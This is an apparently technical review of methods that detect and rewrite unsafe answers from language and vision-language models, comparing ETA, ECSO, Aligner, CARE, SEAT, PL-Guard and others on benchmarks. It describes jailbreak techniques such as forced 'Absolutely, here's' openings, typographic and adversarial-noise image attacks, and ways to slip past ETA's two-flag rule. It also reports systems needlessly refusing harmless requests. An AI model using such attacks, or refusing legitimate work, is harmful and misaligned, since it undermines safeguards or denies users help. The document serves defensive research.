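The format also helps with the missing zero point. ETA gives the reward model the same request every time, so the unknown constant in its scores stays the same and a single threshold makes more sense. Ding and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.06 after looking at the score distributions.

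The drawback is that the reward model isn't given the user's question. Suppose someone sends a photo of a bottle of bleach and a bottle of vinegar and asks, "Can I use both of these on my sink at once?" The model answers "Yes." The reward model receives only that harmless word, which should score high under the fixed instruction. The image check compares the photo of two household bottles with a sentence about porn and violence. Neither check uses the question, so the system can't detect the danger.

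### How far the unsafe rate fell

Ding and colleagues compared ETA with ECSO, a method Gou and colleagues published in 2024. ECSO prompts the vision-language model to check whether its own draft is safe. If the model labels the draft unsafe, it writes a caption for the image and answers again from the caption alone, because text is more likely than an image to trigger its safety training.

The harmful prompts came from four sources. SPA-VL Harm has 265 pictures with questions. MM-SafetyBench has 1,680 prompts whose images combine a generated picture with a harmful phrase, while the question omits the harmful content. FigStep hides the request in typed text, and a harder version adds an instruction to begin the answer with "Absolutely, here's". The cross-modal attack combines the same instruction with an image of adversarial noise, a pattern computed to make the model comply. The table gives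 unsafe rates as percentages.

| Model and method | SPA-VL Harm | MM-SafetyBench | FigStep | FigStep with added instruction | Cross-modal attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 46.0 | 40.5 | 58.6 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| with ECSO | 23.4 | 15.9 | 37.4 | 59.0 | 95.0 |
| with ETA | 17.0 | 15.8 | 7.8 | 22.6 | 22.5 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 7.2 | 19.2 | 41.6 | 44.0 | 15.0 |
| with ETA | 2.6 | 4.0 | 8.2 | 3.2 | 7.5 |

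ETA beat ECSO by a small margin on MM-SafetyBench and by a very large one on the attacks that dictate the opening words. But on LLaVA-1.5-13B, ECSO did better on the plain version of FigStep, with an unsafe rate of 15.0% compared with 22.6% for ETA.

The cross-modal figures are less precise than they look. All of them are multiples of 2.5%, which is consistent with a test of 40 prompts, where each answer would move the rate by 2.5 points. Llama 3.2's fall from 15.0% to 7.5% would then be a change from six unsafe answers to three.

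A guard model, MD-Judge, decided which answers counted as unsafe, so all these rates include its errors. Some of those errors could favour ETA, because guard models can misjudge answers that begin like a refusal and then help anyway, and ETA's opening phrase sometimes produces such answers. The researchers also searched answers for typical refusal phrases, a method they consider less accurate. It is especially unsuitable here because the list includes "as an ai", which is part of ETA's opening phrase, so every answer that ETA rewrites counts as a successful defence.

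On FigStep with the added instruction, 6.8% of the answers from LLaVA-1.5-13B with ETA contained no refusal phrase, but the guard model classified 20.8% as unsafe. At least 14% of the answers therefore contained a refusal phrase and were still classified as unsafe.

### One check or two

Requiring two flags has the clearest effect on the balance between misses and false alarms. Ding and colleagues tested four triggers on LLaVA-1.5-7B, using the same correction each time. The counts in brackets are calculated from the 265 prompts in SPA-VL Harm.

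| Trigger | Unsafe rate on SPA-VL Harm | Mis-evaluation rate | Accuracy on TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 46.04% (122) | – | 58.20% |
| Image check only | 12.45% (33) | 4.44% | 55.52% |
| Answer check only | 13.21% (35) | 1.76% | 57.57% |
| Either check | 11.70% (31) | 5.98% | 55.11% |
| Both checks (ETA) | 16.98% (45) | 0.34% | 58.15% |

The paper doesn't define "mis-evaluation", but it appears to be the share of questions in TextVQA, a harmless test about reading text in pictures, that the trigger flags by mistake. The rate rises as TextVQA accuracy falls, which fits this reading. If 4.44% of questions set off the image check, 1.76% the answer check and 0.34% both, then 5.86% should set off at least one, which is close to the reported 5.98%.

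If the two checks made independent mistakes, about 0.08% of harmless questions would get both flags. The actual rate is four times as high, which suggests that some material causes false alarms in both. Requiring both flags still removed four fifths of the answer check's false alarms, but ten more of the 265 harmful prompts got an unsafe answer.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common harmful prompts are. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 prompts resemble SPA-VL Harm and the rest resemble TextVQA. With the answer check alone, users would get about 13 unsafe answers, and about 174 answers would be rewritten needlessly. With both checks, needless rewrites would fall to about 34, but unsafe answers would rise to about 17.

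Needless rewrites can also make good answers worse. With the image check alone, ETA rewrote 4.44% of the TextVQA answers, and accuracy fell by 2.68 points. If these questions were as easy as the others, about 2.6% of all answers were correct before being rewritten, and nearly all of those must have been marked wrong afterward. Part of the drop may come from the marking, since TextVQA expects a word or a phrase and ETA produces sentences that begin with "As an AI assistant". But such an answer would also poorly serve a user who asked what was written on a street sign.

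The false-alarm rates would probably be higher in ordinary conversation. The reward model's fixed instruction is to give short answers a high score, and TextVQA answers are short. Harmless answers of several paragraphs about medicines or burglar alarms don't benefit from that instruction, and the overlap between the score distributions suggests that the reward model would flag more of them.

### Catching unsafe drafts with the reward score

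The results also put an upper limit on how many unsafe drafts the reward model missed. ETA releases unflagged drafts unchanged, so every unsafe draft the reward model misses is still unsafe in the final count. With the answer check alone, 35 final answers were unsafe, compared with 122 without intervention. If the drafts were the same in both runs, the reward model flagged at least 87 of the 122 unsafe drafts, or 71%. The figure could be higher, because some of the 35 may be answers that it flagged but the correction failed to fix.

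AdvBench isolates the reward model more cleanly because its harmful requests are text only, so ETA had no image to check and relied on the answer score alone. ETA lowered the unsafe rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 10.8% to 3.1%, as did ECSO. When the researchers added the instruction to begin with "Absolutely, here's", the unsafe rate was 98.9% without intervention, 90.2% with ECSO and 2.3% with ETA. By the same reasoning, the reward model flagged at least 97% of the unsafe drafts in this version of the test.

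This is direct evidence that a scalar reward model can trigger correction, at least against a crude attack that makes almost every draft unsafe. But it provides no evidence about false alarms, because a check that flagged every answer would have done just as well.

Under the two-flag rule, ETA releases a draft that the reward model has flagged as unsafe if the picture is harmless. If someone attaches a photo of a clean kitchen sink to the question about unblocking it, and the draft recommends bleach followed by vinegar, the reward model may well score the draft below 0.06. ETA still releases the draft because the image check finds nothing wrong. Without the photo, ETA would have corrected it. An attacker could exploit this by attaching a harmless picture to a harmful text request.

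Ding and colleagues designed the rule for the reverse case. In their example, a user shares a picture of a car being used as a weapon and asks how to prevent such crimes. The image is alarming, but the draft answer recommends community programs and better policing, so the user gets the draft unchanged.

The image check is also weaker than their first test suggests. CLIP's scores clearly separated 100 unsafe images in MM-SafetyBench from 100 everyday photographs in COCO, a standard image collection. But many of the unsafe images were computer-generated pictures with printed captions, so the two groups differed in style as well as safety. *GuardAlign* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that the scores of safe and unsafe images overlap on SPA-VL, whose pictures contain more elements.

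### Most of the gain came from the correction

ETA differs from ECSO in both its trigger and its correction, so the main comparison cannot show which difference matters more. Ding and colleagues therefore combined ECSO's trigger, where the model evaluates its own draft, with ETA's correction. They measured the unsafe rate on the cross-modal attack and accuracy on MMBench, a set of harmless questions about images.

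| Trigger | Correction | LLaVA-1.5-7B: unsafe | LLaVA-1.5-7B: MMBench | InternVL-Chat-1.0-7B: unsafe | InternVL-Chat-1.0-7B: MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 97.5% | 64.60 | 97.5% | 65.21 |
| Self-evaluation | ECSO | 95.0% | 63.83 | 95.0% | 64.35 |
| Self-evaluation | ETA | 25.0% | 64.08 | 32.5% | 63.76 |
| Image and reward scores | ETA | 22.5% | 64.69 | 25.0% | 65.21 |

For LLaVA, changing the correction lowered the unsafe rate by 70 percentage points, and changing the trigger lowered it by another 2.5, which would be one answer in a test of 40. For InternVL, changing the trigger lowered the rate by 7.5 points. The model's self-evaluation must have flagged most of the unsafe drafts, since ETA's correction could not have repaired them otherwise. ECSO failed on this attack mainly because its new answers were as unsafe as the drafts.

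The likely reason is the instruction to begin with "Absolutely, here's". ECSO removes the image but leaves the instruction in the question, so the model can follow it again. ETA writes the opening words itself, so the model can't follow the instruction. ETA's correction is therefore unusually well suited to this attack, and an attacker who knew ETA's opening words could try to write a request that worked with them. The experiment also does not test the fourth combination, ETA's trigger with ECSO's correction.

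The reward model's usefulness as a trigger is easier to see on harmless questions. When self-evaluation triggered ETA's correction, MMBench accuracy fell by 0.5 points for LLaVA and 1.5 points for InternVL. The full system, which uses image and reward scores instead, lowered neither model's accuracy. For these models, the scores were better than self-evaluation mainly because they didn't trigger corrections to good answers.

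The reward model also selects sentences during the correction. Ding and colleagues measured the effect of each part by removing the parts in turn and testing LLaVA-1.5-7B on SPA-VL. GPT-4-Turbo rated the answers from 1 to 10.

| Correction | Unsafe rate | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.04% | 7.64 |
| Best of five sentences only | 32.08% | 8.10 |
| Opening phrase only | 30.94% | 8.25 |
| Opening phrase and best of five by reward score | 16.60% | 8.38 |
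| The same with image relevance (ETA) | 16.98% | 8.50 |

A fixed four-word opening phrase did slightly better than a search with an 8-billion-parameter reward model, but the two work much better together, and the examples show why. In one, a user asks how to exploit loopholes in the driver's license system. With only the opening phrase, the model declines to encourage illegal activities but then describes forgery and bribery. When the reward model also selects the sentences, the answer explains the legal safeguards and the penalties for getting around them.

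Adding the reward model's selection to the opening phrase reduced unsafe answers from 82 to 44 out of 265. This had a larger effect than replacing self-evaluation as the trigger did on the cross-modal attack, though the two tests used different prompts. The image relevance term raised the rating by 0.12 and added one unsafe answer.

The choice of phrase can also affect both the safety and the helpfulness of an answer. One prompt, addressed to a notorious thief, asked how to outsmart car alarms. After "I cannot", the model went on to discuss the tactics of skilled thieves. After "I'm sorry", it refused without offering anything useful. After "As an AI assistant", it declined and explained how to protect a car from theft. These are single examples, but experiments on other correction methods test the trade-off between safety and helpfulness more widely.

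### Helpfulness and added time

ETA hardly changed the results on standard tests of ability. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on VQAv2, a test of questions about photographs, stayed at 78.51%. Scores on the difficult multiple-choice test MMMU-Pro were identical to two decimal places for all six models tested. In contrast, one method of fine-tuning LLaVA for safety lowered its TextVQA accuracy by 2.2 points. But most of these tests call for a letter, a number or a few words, and the reward model's fixed instruction is to score such answers highly. The results show that ETA rarely intervenes on these short answers, but they are little evidence of its effect on long ones.

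SPA-VL Help tests the helpfulness of longer answers with 265 prompts. GPT-4-Turbo judged ETA's answer at least as helpful as the original model's in 96.6% of comparisons. This figure includes ties, which are unavoidable when the trigger leaves the draft unchanged. The figure was 80.8% against ECSO, and 54.6% and 56.7% against two versions of LLaVA with safety fine-tuning.

In the ablation, the rating prompt told GPT-4-Turbo to consider harmlessness, helpfulness and detail together, so the rise from 7.64 to 8.50 may partly reflect the safety gain already found. No users took part in either evaluation.

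On harmless questions, ETA added about 0.1 seconds per answer, compared with 0.39 for ECSO. The original answers took only 0.22 to 0.52 seconds, so the relative increase ranged from about a fifth to almost two thirds.

Harmful prompts take much longer because they trigger the correction. Zhu and colleagues report that LLaVA-1.5-7B took 37 minutes to complete the SPA-VL safety test without ETA and two and a half hours with it, about four times as long. On MM-SafetyBench, the time rose from about five hours to 13 hours and 40 minutes. A service that receives few harmful prompts could tolerate the average slowdown, but an attacker could send prompts that trigger the correction and use up the service's computing capacity.

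### Newer models and later systems

ETA's results date from a period when base models were weak. Ding and colleagues first tested four models, then added LLaVA-NeXT-8B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B-Chat and Llama 3.2 11B Vision in a revised version. All seven came out in 2023 or 2024. Zhu and colleagues used the same seven in 2026, but their unsafe rates for ETA match the original ones exactly, so they don't count as an independent retest. *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (2026) adapts ETA to decide whether a photo breaks written rules for places such as kitchens and building sites, so its results cannot show whether ETA still makes a chatbot's answers safer.

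Many newer models refuse harmful requests with images on their own. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) reports refusal rates from 76.6% for InternVL 3.5 to 96.5% for Qwen3.5 on HADES, another set of image-based attacks. A system like ETA would have fewer unsafe drafts to catch from these models, so false alarms would matter relatively more. Such a system could still be useful, because all five models tested refused less often when the prompts used neutral wording.

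ECSO has performed poorly in later tests. *Risk Awareness Injection* (2026) reports that it lowered the average attack success rate on Qwen2-VL-7B only from 49.4% to 45.4% across six kinds of harm from MM-SafetyBench. Ding and colleagues had found that ECSO cut LLaVA's unsafe rate on the same benchmark by more than half. The models, prompts and measures differ, but the gap is a reason not to assume that ETA's gains carry over to newer models either.

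*DefenSee* (2025) found that ECSO wrongly refused only 3% to 4% of harmless requests on two open models but let 35% to 43% of attacks through. *DefenSee* attributes both results to the model's judgment of its own answers. The experiment with exchanged triggers points to ECSO's correction step as another possible cause of the successful attacks, since self-evaluation worked well there when a better correction followed it.

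Several successors to ETA drop the reward model to save computation. Zhu and colleagues' GuardAlign divides the image into patches and compares each with descriptions of unsafe content. It blanks out the suspicious patches and strengthens the influence of the opening phrase as the model writes. With GuardAlign, LLaVA-1.5-7B had an unsafe rate of 10.3% on SPA-VL, compared with 17.0% with ETA, and the test took 42 minutes. GuardAlign acts before and during writing, so it has no finished draft to score.

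Park, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Misses Visual Risk*, object that a second model and repeated generation require extra memory and computation. Their system estimates the risk from the first few words the model is about to write, using a version of the request that includes a short description of the image. It then shifts the model's internal activity towards a refusal, more strongly when the risk is higher. This is faster than rewriting, but the user gets a refusal where ETA tries to give a safe and relevant answer.

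Other successors keep a safety score but apply it to smaller pieces of text. *EcoAlign* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes answers from GPT-4o that explain a crime step by step and end with advice to study cybersecurity or the law. If a system adds up the scores of the parts, the harmless ending can offset the harmful steps. EcoAlign therefore gives a chain of reasoning the score of its least safe step. ETA scores the whole text at once instead of adding up scores, but one dangerous sentence still may not outweigh several harmless ones.

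*SafeRI* (2026) moves the check to every token, the word or part of a word that a model writes at each step. A recognizer estimates the risk from the model's internal state, and a high estimate switches on a small set of extra safety weights for the next token. The model can shift to a safer answer mid-sentence without generating five alternatives. But the intervention always comes one token late, and the system doesn't rewrite what the model has already written.

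## Experiments comparing ways to correct a flagged answer

In ETA, the method of correction mattered more than the trigger. Other systems rewrite a finished answer, correct each sentence before the model writes the next one, or delete the latest words and continue in a safer direction. Many of these have no trigger and run on every answer, so their results include any damage to good answers as well as repairs to bad ones.

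### Rewriting the whole answer

One approach is to train a second model as an editor. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, did this with 50,000 examples, each containing a question, an answer and a corrected answer. The original answers came from open models such as Alpaca-7B and Vicuna. GPT-4, Llama 2 70B Chat and human annotators revised them to be more helpful, harmless and honest, but left an answer alone if it already met the standard. The editor first practised copying answers unchanged and then learned the corrections. Its training loss is

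$$L = -\log \mu(y_c \mid y_o, x)$$

where $\mu$ is the probability that the editor gives to the corrected answer $y_c$ after reading the request $x$ and the original answer $y_o$. The loss contains no safety score, so the editor learns what to change from the examples alone.

The editor needs only the text of an answer, so it can correct answers from models whose weights are private. Ji and colleagues tested it on 11 models, with questions from BeaverTails and from HarmfulQA, another set of harmful questions. On average, the 7-billion-parameter editor improved harmlessness by 23.8% and helpfulness by 21.9% compared with the original answers. The paper's abstract gives a helpfulness gain of 68.9%, but this matches the average for separate tests of empathy and reasoning. These figures don't show what share of the edited answers were still unsafe.

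The editor did much less for models that were already safe. It improved the harmlessness of Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, by 47.0% on BeaverTails and 70.7% on HarmfulQA. For Llama 2 70B Chat, the gains were 2.4% and 4.1%, and its answers on HarmfulQA became 6.6% less helpful. A developer correcting a modern chatbot will probably see results closer to those for Llama 2 70B Chat.

The researchers also asked four of the models to revise their own answers. In one method, the model critiqued its answer first. Another used prompts from Constitutional AI, which gives a model written principles to follow. The averages below are calculated from the results for each model.

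| Method | Average gain in harmlessness | Average gain in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained editor | 28.5% | 21.8% |
| Revision with Constitutional AI prompts | 17.2% | 11.1% |
| Self-critique | 7.3% | 21.1% |

The trained editor's main advantage over self-critique was in safety. Self-critique even made one model's answers 11.6% less harmless.

### Learning from the best and worst drafts

In *Test-Time Preference Optimization* (TPO), Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) use a reward model to help a language model improve its own answers, without further training any model.

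1. The language model writes five answers, and the reward model scores them.
2. The language model compares the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one and describes their strengths and weaknesses.
3. It turns this critique into instructions for a better answer.
4. It writes five new answers using the instructions, and the reward model scores those too.
5. After two rounds of steps 2 to 4, the system returns the highest-scoring of all 15 answers.

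The critique helps more than extra sampling does. GPT-4 preferred TPO's answer to the best of 60 ordinary samples in 57.5% of comparisons, although the comparisons used general prompts rather than safety tests. TPO also needs extra computation to write the critiques.

The safety gains were smaller. XSTest is a set of 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to blow up a balloon, and 200 unsafe requests. A model scores a point when it answers a harmless request or refuses an unsafe one. TPO raised Llama 3.1 70B Instruct's accuracy from 88.7% to 89.6%, or about four more correct responses, and Mistral Small's from 87.1% to 90.7%, or about 16 more. The combined score does not show whether the models gave fewer unsafe answers or fewer needless refusals.

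On BeaverTails, the average score of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct rose from −6.4 to −3.6. But the same reward model selected the answers and scored them, and it is a general reward model, not a safety judge. The rise shows that the selection worked as designed, but it is weak evidence that the answers became safer.

TPO also depends on the language model's ability to use a critique. The scores of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fell with each round, which Li and colleagues attribute to its weaker ability to follow instructions. The method also needs a lot of computation, about 9.3 quadrillion calculations per request. The researchers compare this with the 72,840 quadrillion needed to train a 70-billion-parameter model on preferences. But training happens only once, so TPO uses more computation in total after about 7,800 requests.

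In *Textual Self-Attention Network* (TSAN), Mo, Ruan and colleagues (2026) try to combine the strengths of several drafts. The language model analyses the four highest-scoring answers, merges their best parts into a new one, then critiques and revises the result. The reward model chooses the answers for the next round.

On the open model gpt-oss-20b, XSTest accuracy was 84.5% without correction, 86.0% with TPO and 86.3% with TSAN. The two methods differ by about one request. TSAN did better than TPO on Llama 3.1 8B, where TSAN raised the reward score and TPO lowered it. On Qwen-3-Plus, a larger commercial model, TSAN raised XSTest accuracy from 75.1% to 81.9%.

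Qwen-3-Plus also won more comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness, but its win rate fell from 65.1% to 57.6% when adjusted for answer length. TSAN may therefore have made the answers longer without making them much better. The two papers' scores aren't directly comparable because Mo and colleagues used a compressed version of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct that scored only 69.2% on XSTest before correction.

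### Correcting text before the model continues

If an editor waits for the complete answer, the main model can't build on the corrections. In *Stream Aligner*, Lou, Ji and colleagues (2025) send each sentence to a small editor as soon as the main model writes it. The editor copies or rewrites the sentence, and the main model continues from the editor's version. In the sink example, an editor could replace the suggestion to add vinegar with a warning against mixing cleaners, and the next sentence would follow from the warning. The user could also start reading before the answer is complete.

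A 2-billion-parameter editor improved the helpfulness of Llama 2 70B Chat by up to 41.2% and its harmlessness by up to 36.0%, as judged by GPT-4. These gains are far larger than Aligner's on the same model, but each is the best result across different numbers of corrected sentences, so the two may come from different settings. Elsewhere, the paper gives 76.1% as the maximum for helpfulness. With more corrections, harmlessness kept rising, but helpfulness eventually fell because the answers became too wordy.

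*CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) corrects text only after a guard model flags it. As in the rollback test of Qwen3Guard, the system hides the latest 40 tokens from the user and tries up to five times to replace them. Every 20 tokens, the guard model checks the request and the whole answer so far.

The researchers compared several ways to replace a flagged answer, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and prompts from BeaverTails. In one, the model criticises its own answer, beginning with the words "oh I'm sorry, I just realized". Another, contrastive decoding, compares the model's token preferences with those of a deliberately unsafe model and steers away from tokens the unsafe model favours.

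| Replacement method | Harmful answers | Quality | Average wait in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write again without new instructions | 10.06% | 58.34 | 66.15 |
| Start with the apology | 6.09% | 55.24 | 54.24 |
| Criticise the answer | 5.79% | 54.72 | 58.26 |
| Criticise the answer, starting with the apology | 4.53% | 55.95 | 57.06 |
| Contrastive decoding | 4.57% | 49.63 | 57.71 |

A classifier from HarmBench identified the harmful answers. The quality score is the percentage of answers that GPT-4o preferred to its own.

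Without correction, 12.28% of answers were harmful, so retrying alone helped little. The model probably tends to repeat its mistake when it starts from the same text with the same instructions. ECSO had a similar problem with the cross-modal attack. Asking the model to criticise its answer encourages it to change direction, although the user may then see it stop and apologise halfway through.

With a 20-token buffer, the harmful rate levelled off at about 4.5% even when CARE could try up to 28 times. A larger buffer with one retry lowered it to about 1%, but users waited for about 120 tokens on average, and answer quality fell. A larger buffer probably works better because CARE can discard more of the text that led to the unsafe words. With a small buffer, every attempt continues from text that the user has already seen and that CARE cannot take back.

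### When the only correction is a refusal

A safety check that runs while an answer is being written can flag a harmless answer because of one alarming word, such as the command "kill" in instructions for closing a Linux program. Tan, Dong and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Calibrating Inference Time Alignment with Sequence-level Risk Accumulation* (SEAT) by averaging the risk over time.

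SEAT writes four versions of an answer in parallel. Its reward model gives a safety score to each possible next token, whereas the reward models described so far score pieces of text. The system turns these scores into values $s_t(v)$ between 0 and 1, where higher means safer. If the language model gives token $v$ a probability of $p_t(v)$, the risk at step $t$ is

$$U_t = \sum_v p_t(v)\big(1 - s_t(v)\big)$$

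The sum covers only the most probable tokens. SEAT combines the result with the earlier risk:

$$R_t = \rho R_{t-1} + (1-\rho)U_t$$

A higher $\rho$ gives more weight to earlier tokens. If $\rho$ is 0.8, the running risk is 0.1, and the risk at the next step is 0.9, the running risk rises only to 0.26. After three more steps with a risk of 0.9, it reaches 0.57.

SEAT then gives each version a safety score, based partly on that version's running risk and partly on how that risk compares with those of the other versions. If all four scores fall below a threshold, SEAT stops and refuses. Otherwise it returns the safest version.

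Tan and colleagues tested Vicuna-7B against four kinds of jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around safety training. They also counted how often it refused harmless requests that look dangerous, taken from XSTest and OR-Bench.

| Version of SEAT | Successful attacks, by type | Needless refusals on XSTest | Needless refusals on OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0–6% | 3% | 9% |
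| No comparison between versions | 2–10% | 41% | 65% |
| No comparison and no averaging over time | 0–4% | 93% | 85% |
| No refusal and no averaging over time | 64–82% | – | – |

Averaging over time cut needless refusals on XSTest from 93% to 41%, and comparing the four versions then cut them to 3%. But when the system had to choose the safest version instead of refusing, most attacks succeeded. Much of SEAT's protection therefore appears to come from refusals, so users with harmless requests get no help when it refuses by mistake.

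Llama 2 7B Chat did less well, refusing 10% of the harmless XSTest requests and 26% of those from OR-Bench. The main comparison doesn't include the models without a defence, so it's unclear how many of these refusals SEAT caused. On ordinary harmless prompts, SEAT increased the average response time from 22.8 to 31.4 seconds. Responses to harmful prompts took slightly less time with SEAT than without it, probably because refusals end the answer early.

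### Is it better to rewrite or to steer from the start?

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aware Contrastive Decoding for Contextual Safety in Multimodal Large Language Models* (SafeCoDe), directly compared rewriting with control during generation in models that answer questions about images. One test, MSSBench, pairs the same question with safe and dangerous pictures. For example, a question about how to run faster might come with a picture of a park or a cliff. A model that always helps gets about half of the cases right. The other test, MOSSBench, has 300 harmless requests with pictures that may look alarming.

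SafeCoDe first has GPT-4o describe the picture and decide whether the request is safe in that setting. SafeCoDe then uses this verdict to make refusal words such as "sorry" more or less likely during the first five tokens. It also compares the model's token preferences for the original picture with those for a noisy copy, which gives the picture's content more influence.

For the comparison, the models wrote their answers normally, and GPT-4o checked each one once. It received the picture, the request and the answer, with instructions to keep a safe answer and turn an unsafe one into a refusal or a safer alternative.

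| Model and method | Accuracy on MSSBench | Needless refusals on MOSSBench |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 50.76% | 7.33% |
| with GPT-4o rewriting | 66.10% | 7.10% |
| with SafeCoDe | 74.08% | 6.00% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 53.39% | 23.67% |
| with GPT-4o rewriting | 60.75% | 18.40% |
| with SafeCoDe | 64.96% | 6.33% |

Rewriting helped both models, but SafeCoDe did better on both tests. Part of the difference probably comes from the rewriter's instructions, which didn't call for changing needless refusals because they are still safe answers. SafeCoDe makes refusals less likely whenever GPT-4o classifies the situation as safe. Telling the rewriter to fix needless refusals might have removed much of the difference on Qwen3-VL.

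The experiment also tested only one version of rewriting. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o process every answer once, with no safety score to select which ones needed rewriting and no second check or retry. They identify refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry". If they also used this search on the rewritten answers, a warning or a safe alternative without such a phrase may have counted as a failure.

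With Qwen3-VL, SafeCoDe handled only 37% of the dangerous conversational cases correctly, compared with 94% of the safe ones. Its judge also runs before the model has written anything, so it would miss the danger in the sink example. A rewriter can catch this kind of error, and it also works with commercial models whose token probabilities outside developers can't change.

### Repairing unsafe answers and needless refusals

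In *PL-Guard*, Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system that looks for both kinds of mistake. A language model reads the request and the draft and estimates the probability that each of 16 statements is true, such as "the request concerns cyber abuse" and "the answer gives steps". A program then combines these probabilities using written rules. One rule treats a draft as unsafe if both of those statements are true.

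If any safety rule has a probability above 0.5, the system recommends a refusal or a rewrite. If not, it checks the rules about needless refusals and may recommend a more helpful answer. If no rule of either kind exceeds the threshold, it recommends keeping the draft.

In one test, the model refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. The system gave a probability of 0.867 that the answer was a refusal and 0.621 that the context was harmless. Their product, about 0.54, was just high enough to trigger a correction. Multiplying the probabilities makes the threshold stricter than it looks, because two statements with a probability of 0.7 each produce only 0.49.

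The researchers tested the system on XSTest with Phi-3-medium, a 14-billion-parameter model. They compared it with two other methods. In one, an LLM judge explained what was wrong with a draft before the model rewrote it. In the other, the researchers only put the safety policy in the prompt. A separate Qwen model evaluated the results.

| Method | Unsafe answers (of 200) | Needless refusals (of 250) | Average time |
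|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 44 | 5 | 12.3 s |
| Policy in the prompt | 0 | 83 | 14.8 s |
| LLM judge and rewriting | 12 | 13 | 33.4 s |
| PL-Guard | 1 | 36 | 30.4 s |

PL-Guard prevented 11 more unsafe answers than the LLM judge but caused 23 more needless refusals. Although it has rules for repairing needless refusals, it produced far more of them than the uncorrected model. The repair prompt may contribute to this because it contains the request, the rule probabilities and the recommended action, but not the draft. The model therefore has to write a new answer, and a list of possible dangers may make it overly cautious.

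The rules let an operator see why the system intervened and change the relevant rule, but they can't correct bad estimates. When someone asked for another person's official record, the language model assigned only a 6% probability that the request was harmful, so the system recommended keeping the draft. Chatterji and colleagues suggest adding statements about privacy and authorisation, although increasing the number of statements from 16 to 24 left both error rates unchanged.

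The measured rate of needless refusals also depended heavily on how refusals were counted. For the policy prompt, the rate was 98.8% when measured by searching for refusal phrases, but 33.2% when measured by the Qwen evaluator. SEAT's figures for needless refusals also come from a phrase search, so they may be similarly unreliable.

### What a trigger saves and what it risks

The systems differ in how much text they expose to correction.

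| System | When it acts | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Aligner | On every answer | Copies or edits the complete text |
| TPO and TSAN | On every request | Write new answers based on a critique |
| Stream Aligner | On every sentence | Copies or edits the sentence |
| GPT-4o rewriter in the SafeCoDe test | On every answer | Keeps or rewrites the complete text |
| CARE | After a guard model's flag | Replaces the latest hidden tokens |
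| PL-Guard | When a rule passes 0.5 | Writes a new answer |
| SEAT | When all four versions fall below the threshold | Refuses |

CARE provides the clearest evidence that a trigger can keep a correction from damaging good answers. When Hu and colleagues applied contrastive decoding at full strength to every token, 6.55% of answers were harmful and the quality score fell to 0.01. When they used it only after a flag, 4.57% were harmful and the quality score was 49.63. The trigger was not the only difference, because the second system could also check its replacements and try again. Still, the score of 0.01 shows that full-strength contrastive decoding damages quality too much to use on every answer.

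The trigger improved quality less when the correction was gentler. The researchers also tested a method that uses a safety score to choose each token. Its quality score was 53.12 when it ran continuously and 56.20 when it ran only after a flag. The harmful rate fell from 11.59% to 6.59%. An editor such as Aligner may need a trigger even less, because it can leave a good answer unchanged.

A trigger can also save computation. If a judge flagged 5% of requests, using TPO only on those would reduce its average computation per request from 9.3 to about 0.5 quadrillion calculations, plus those needed to write and score the first draft. Li and colleagues did not test TPO this way.

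The risk is that the system never corrects unsafe answers that the judge misses. Suppose 500 of 10,000 drafts are unsafe and correction fails on 10% of the unsafe drafts it receives. Suppose also that the judge misses 12% of unsafe drafts and flags 22% of safe ones, the error rates Eiras and colleagues measured for the HarmBench classifier.

| | Correct every draft | Correct only flagged drafts |
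|---|---|---|
| Drafts corrected | 10,000 | 2,530 |
| Safe drafts corrected needlessly | 9,500 | 2,090 |
| Unsafe answers that reach users | 50 | 104 |

In this example, the trigger avoids almost three quarters of the corrections but doubles the number of unsafe answers. The real difference could be smaller, because the corrector may fail to fix the unsafe drafts that the judge wrongly passes. Repeated attempts add another risk, because an imperfect judge may eventually pass an unsafe answer by chance.

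A trigger can also switch on a correction for the rest of the answer. Hu and colleagues tried this with contrastive decoding. Their system rolled back once, after the first flag, and then stopped checking. At full strength, the method lowered the harmful rate from 4.57% to 3.54% and the average wait from 58 to 40 tokens, but the quality score fell from 49.63 to 45.41.

All of these experiments used test prompts rather than requests from a live service, so they don't show how often a corrector would alter good answers in normal use. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* and OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describe how to detect unsafe text, but neither gives error rates for rewriting it.

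## Statistical methods for setting the threshold

Most of the triggers described so far use hand-chosen thresholds. ETA's cutoff of 0.06 for the reward score, for example, came from looking at how the scores of safe and unsafe answers were distributed. Statistical methods can calculate the threshold instead, and some guarantee a limit on future errors. In the examples below, a higher risk score means a less safe answer.

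### Base rates and the cost of each error

Suppose a chatbot writes 10,000 drafts, of which 100 are unsafe. The safety judge misses 2% of the unsafe drafts and falsely flags 12% of the safe ones.

| | Flagged | Released |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe drafts (100) | 98 | 2 |
| Safe drafts (9,900) | 1,188 | 8,712 |

The system rewrites 1,286 drafts, but only 98 of them, about 8%, need it. This share depends heavily on the base rate, the proportion of drafts that are unsafe. With the same judge, 48% of the rewrites would be needed if 1,000 drafts were unsafe, and fewer than 1% if only 10 were.

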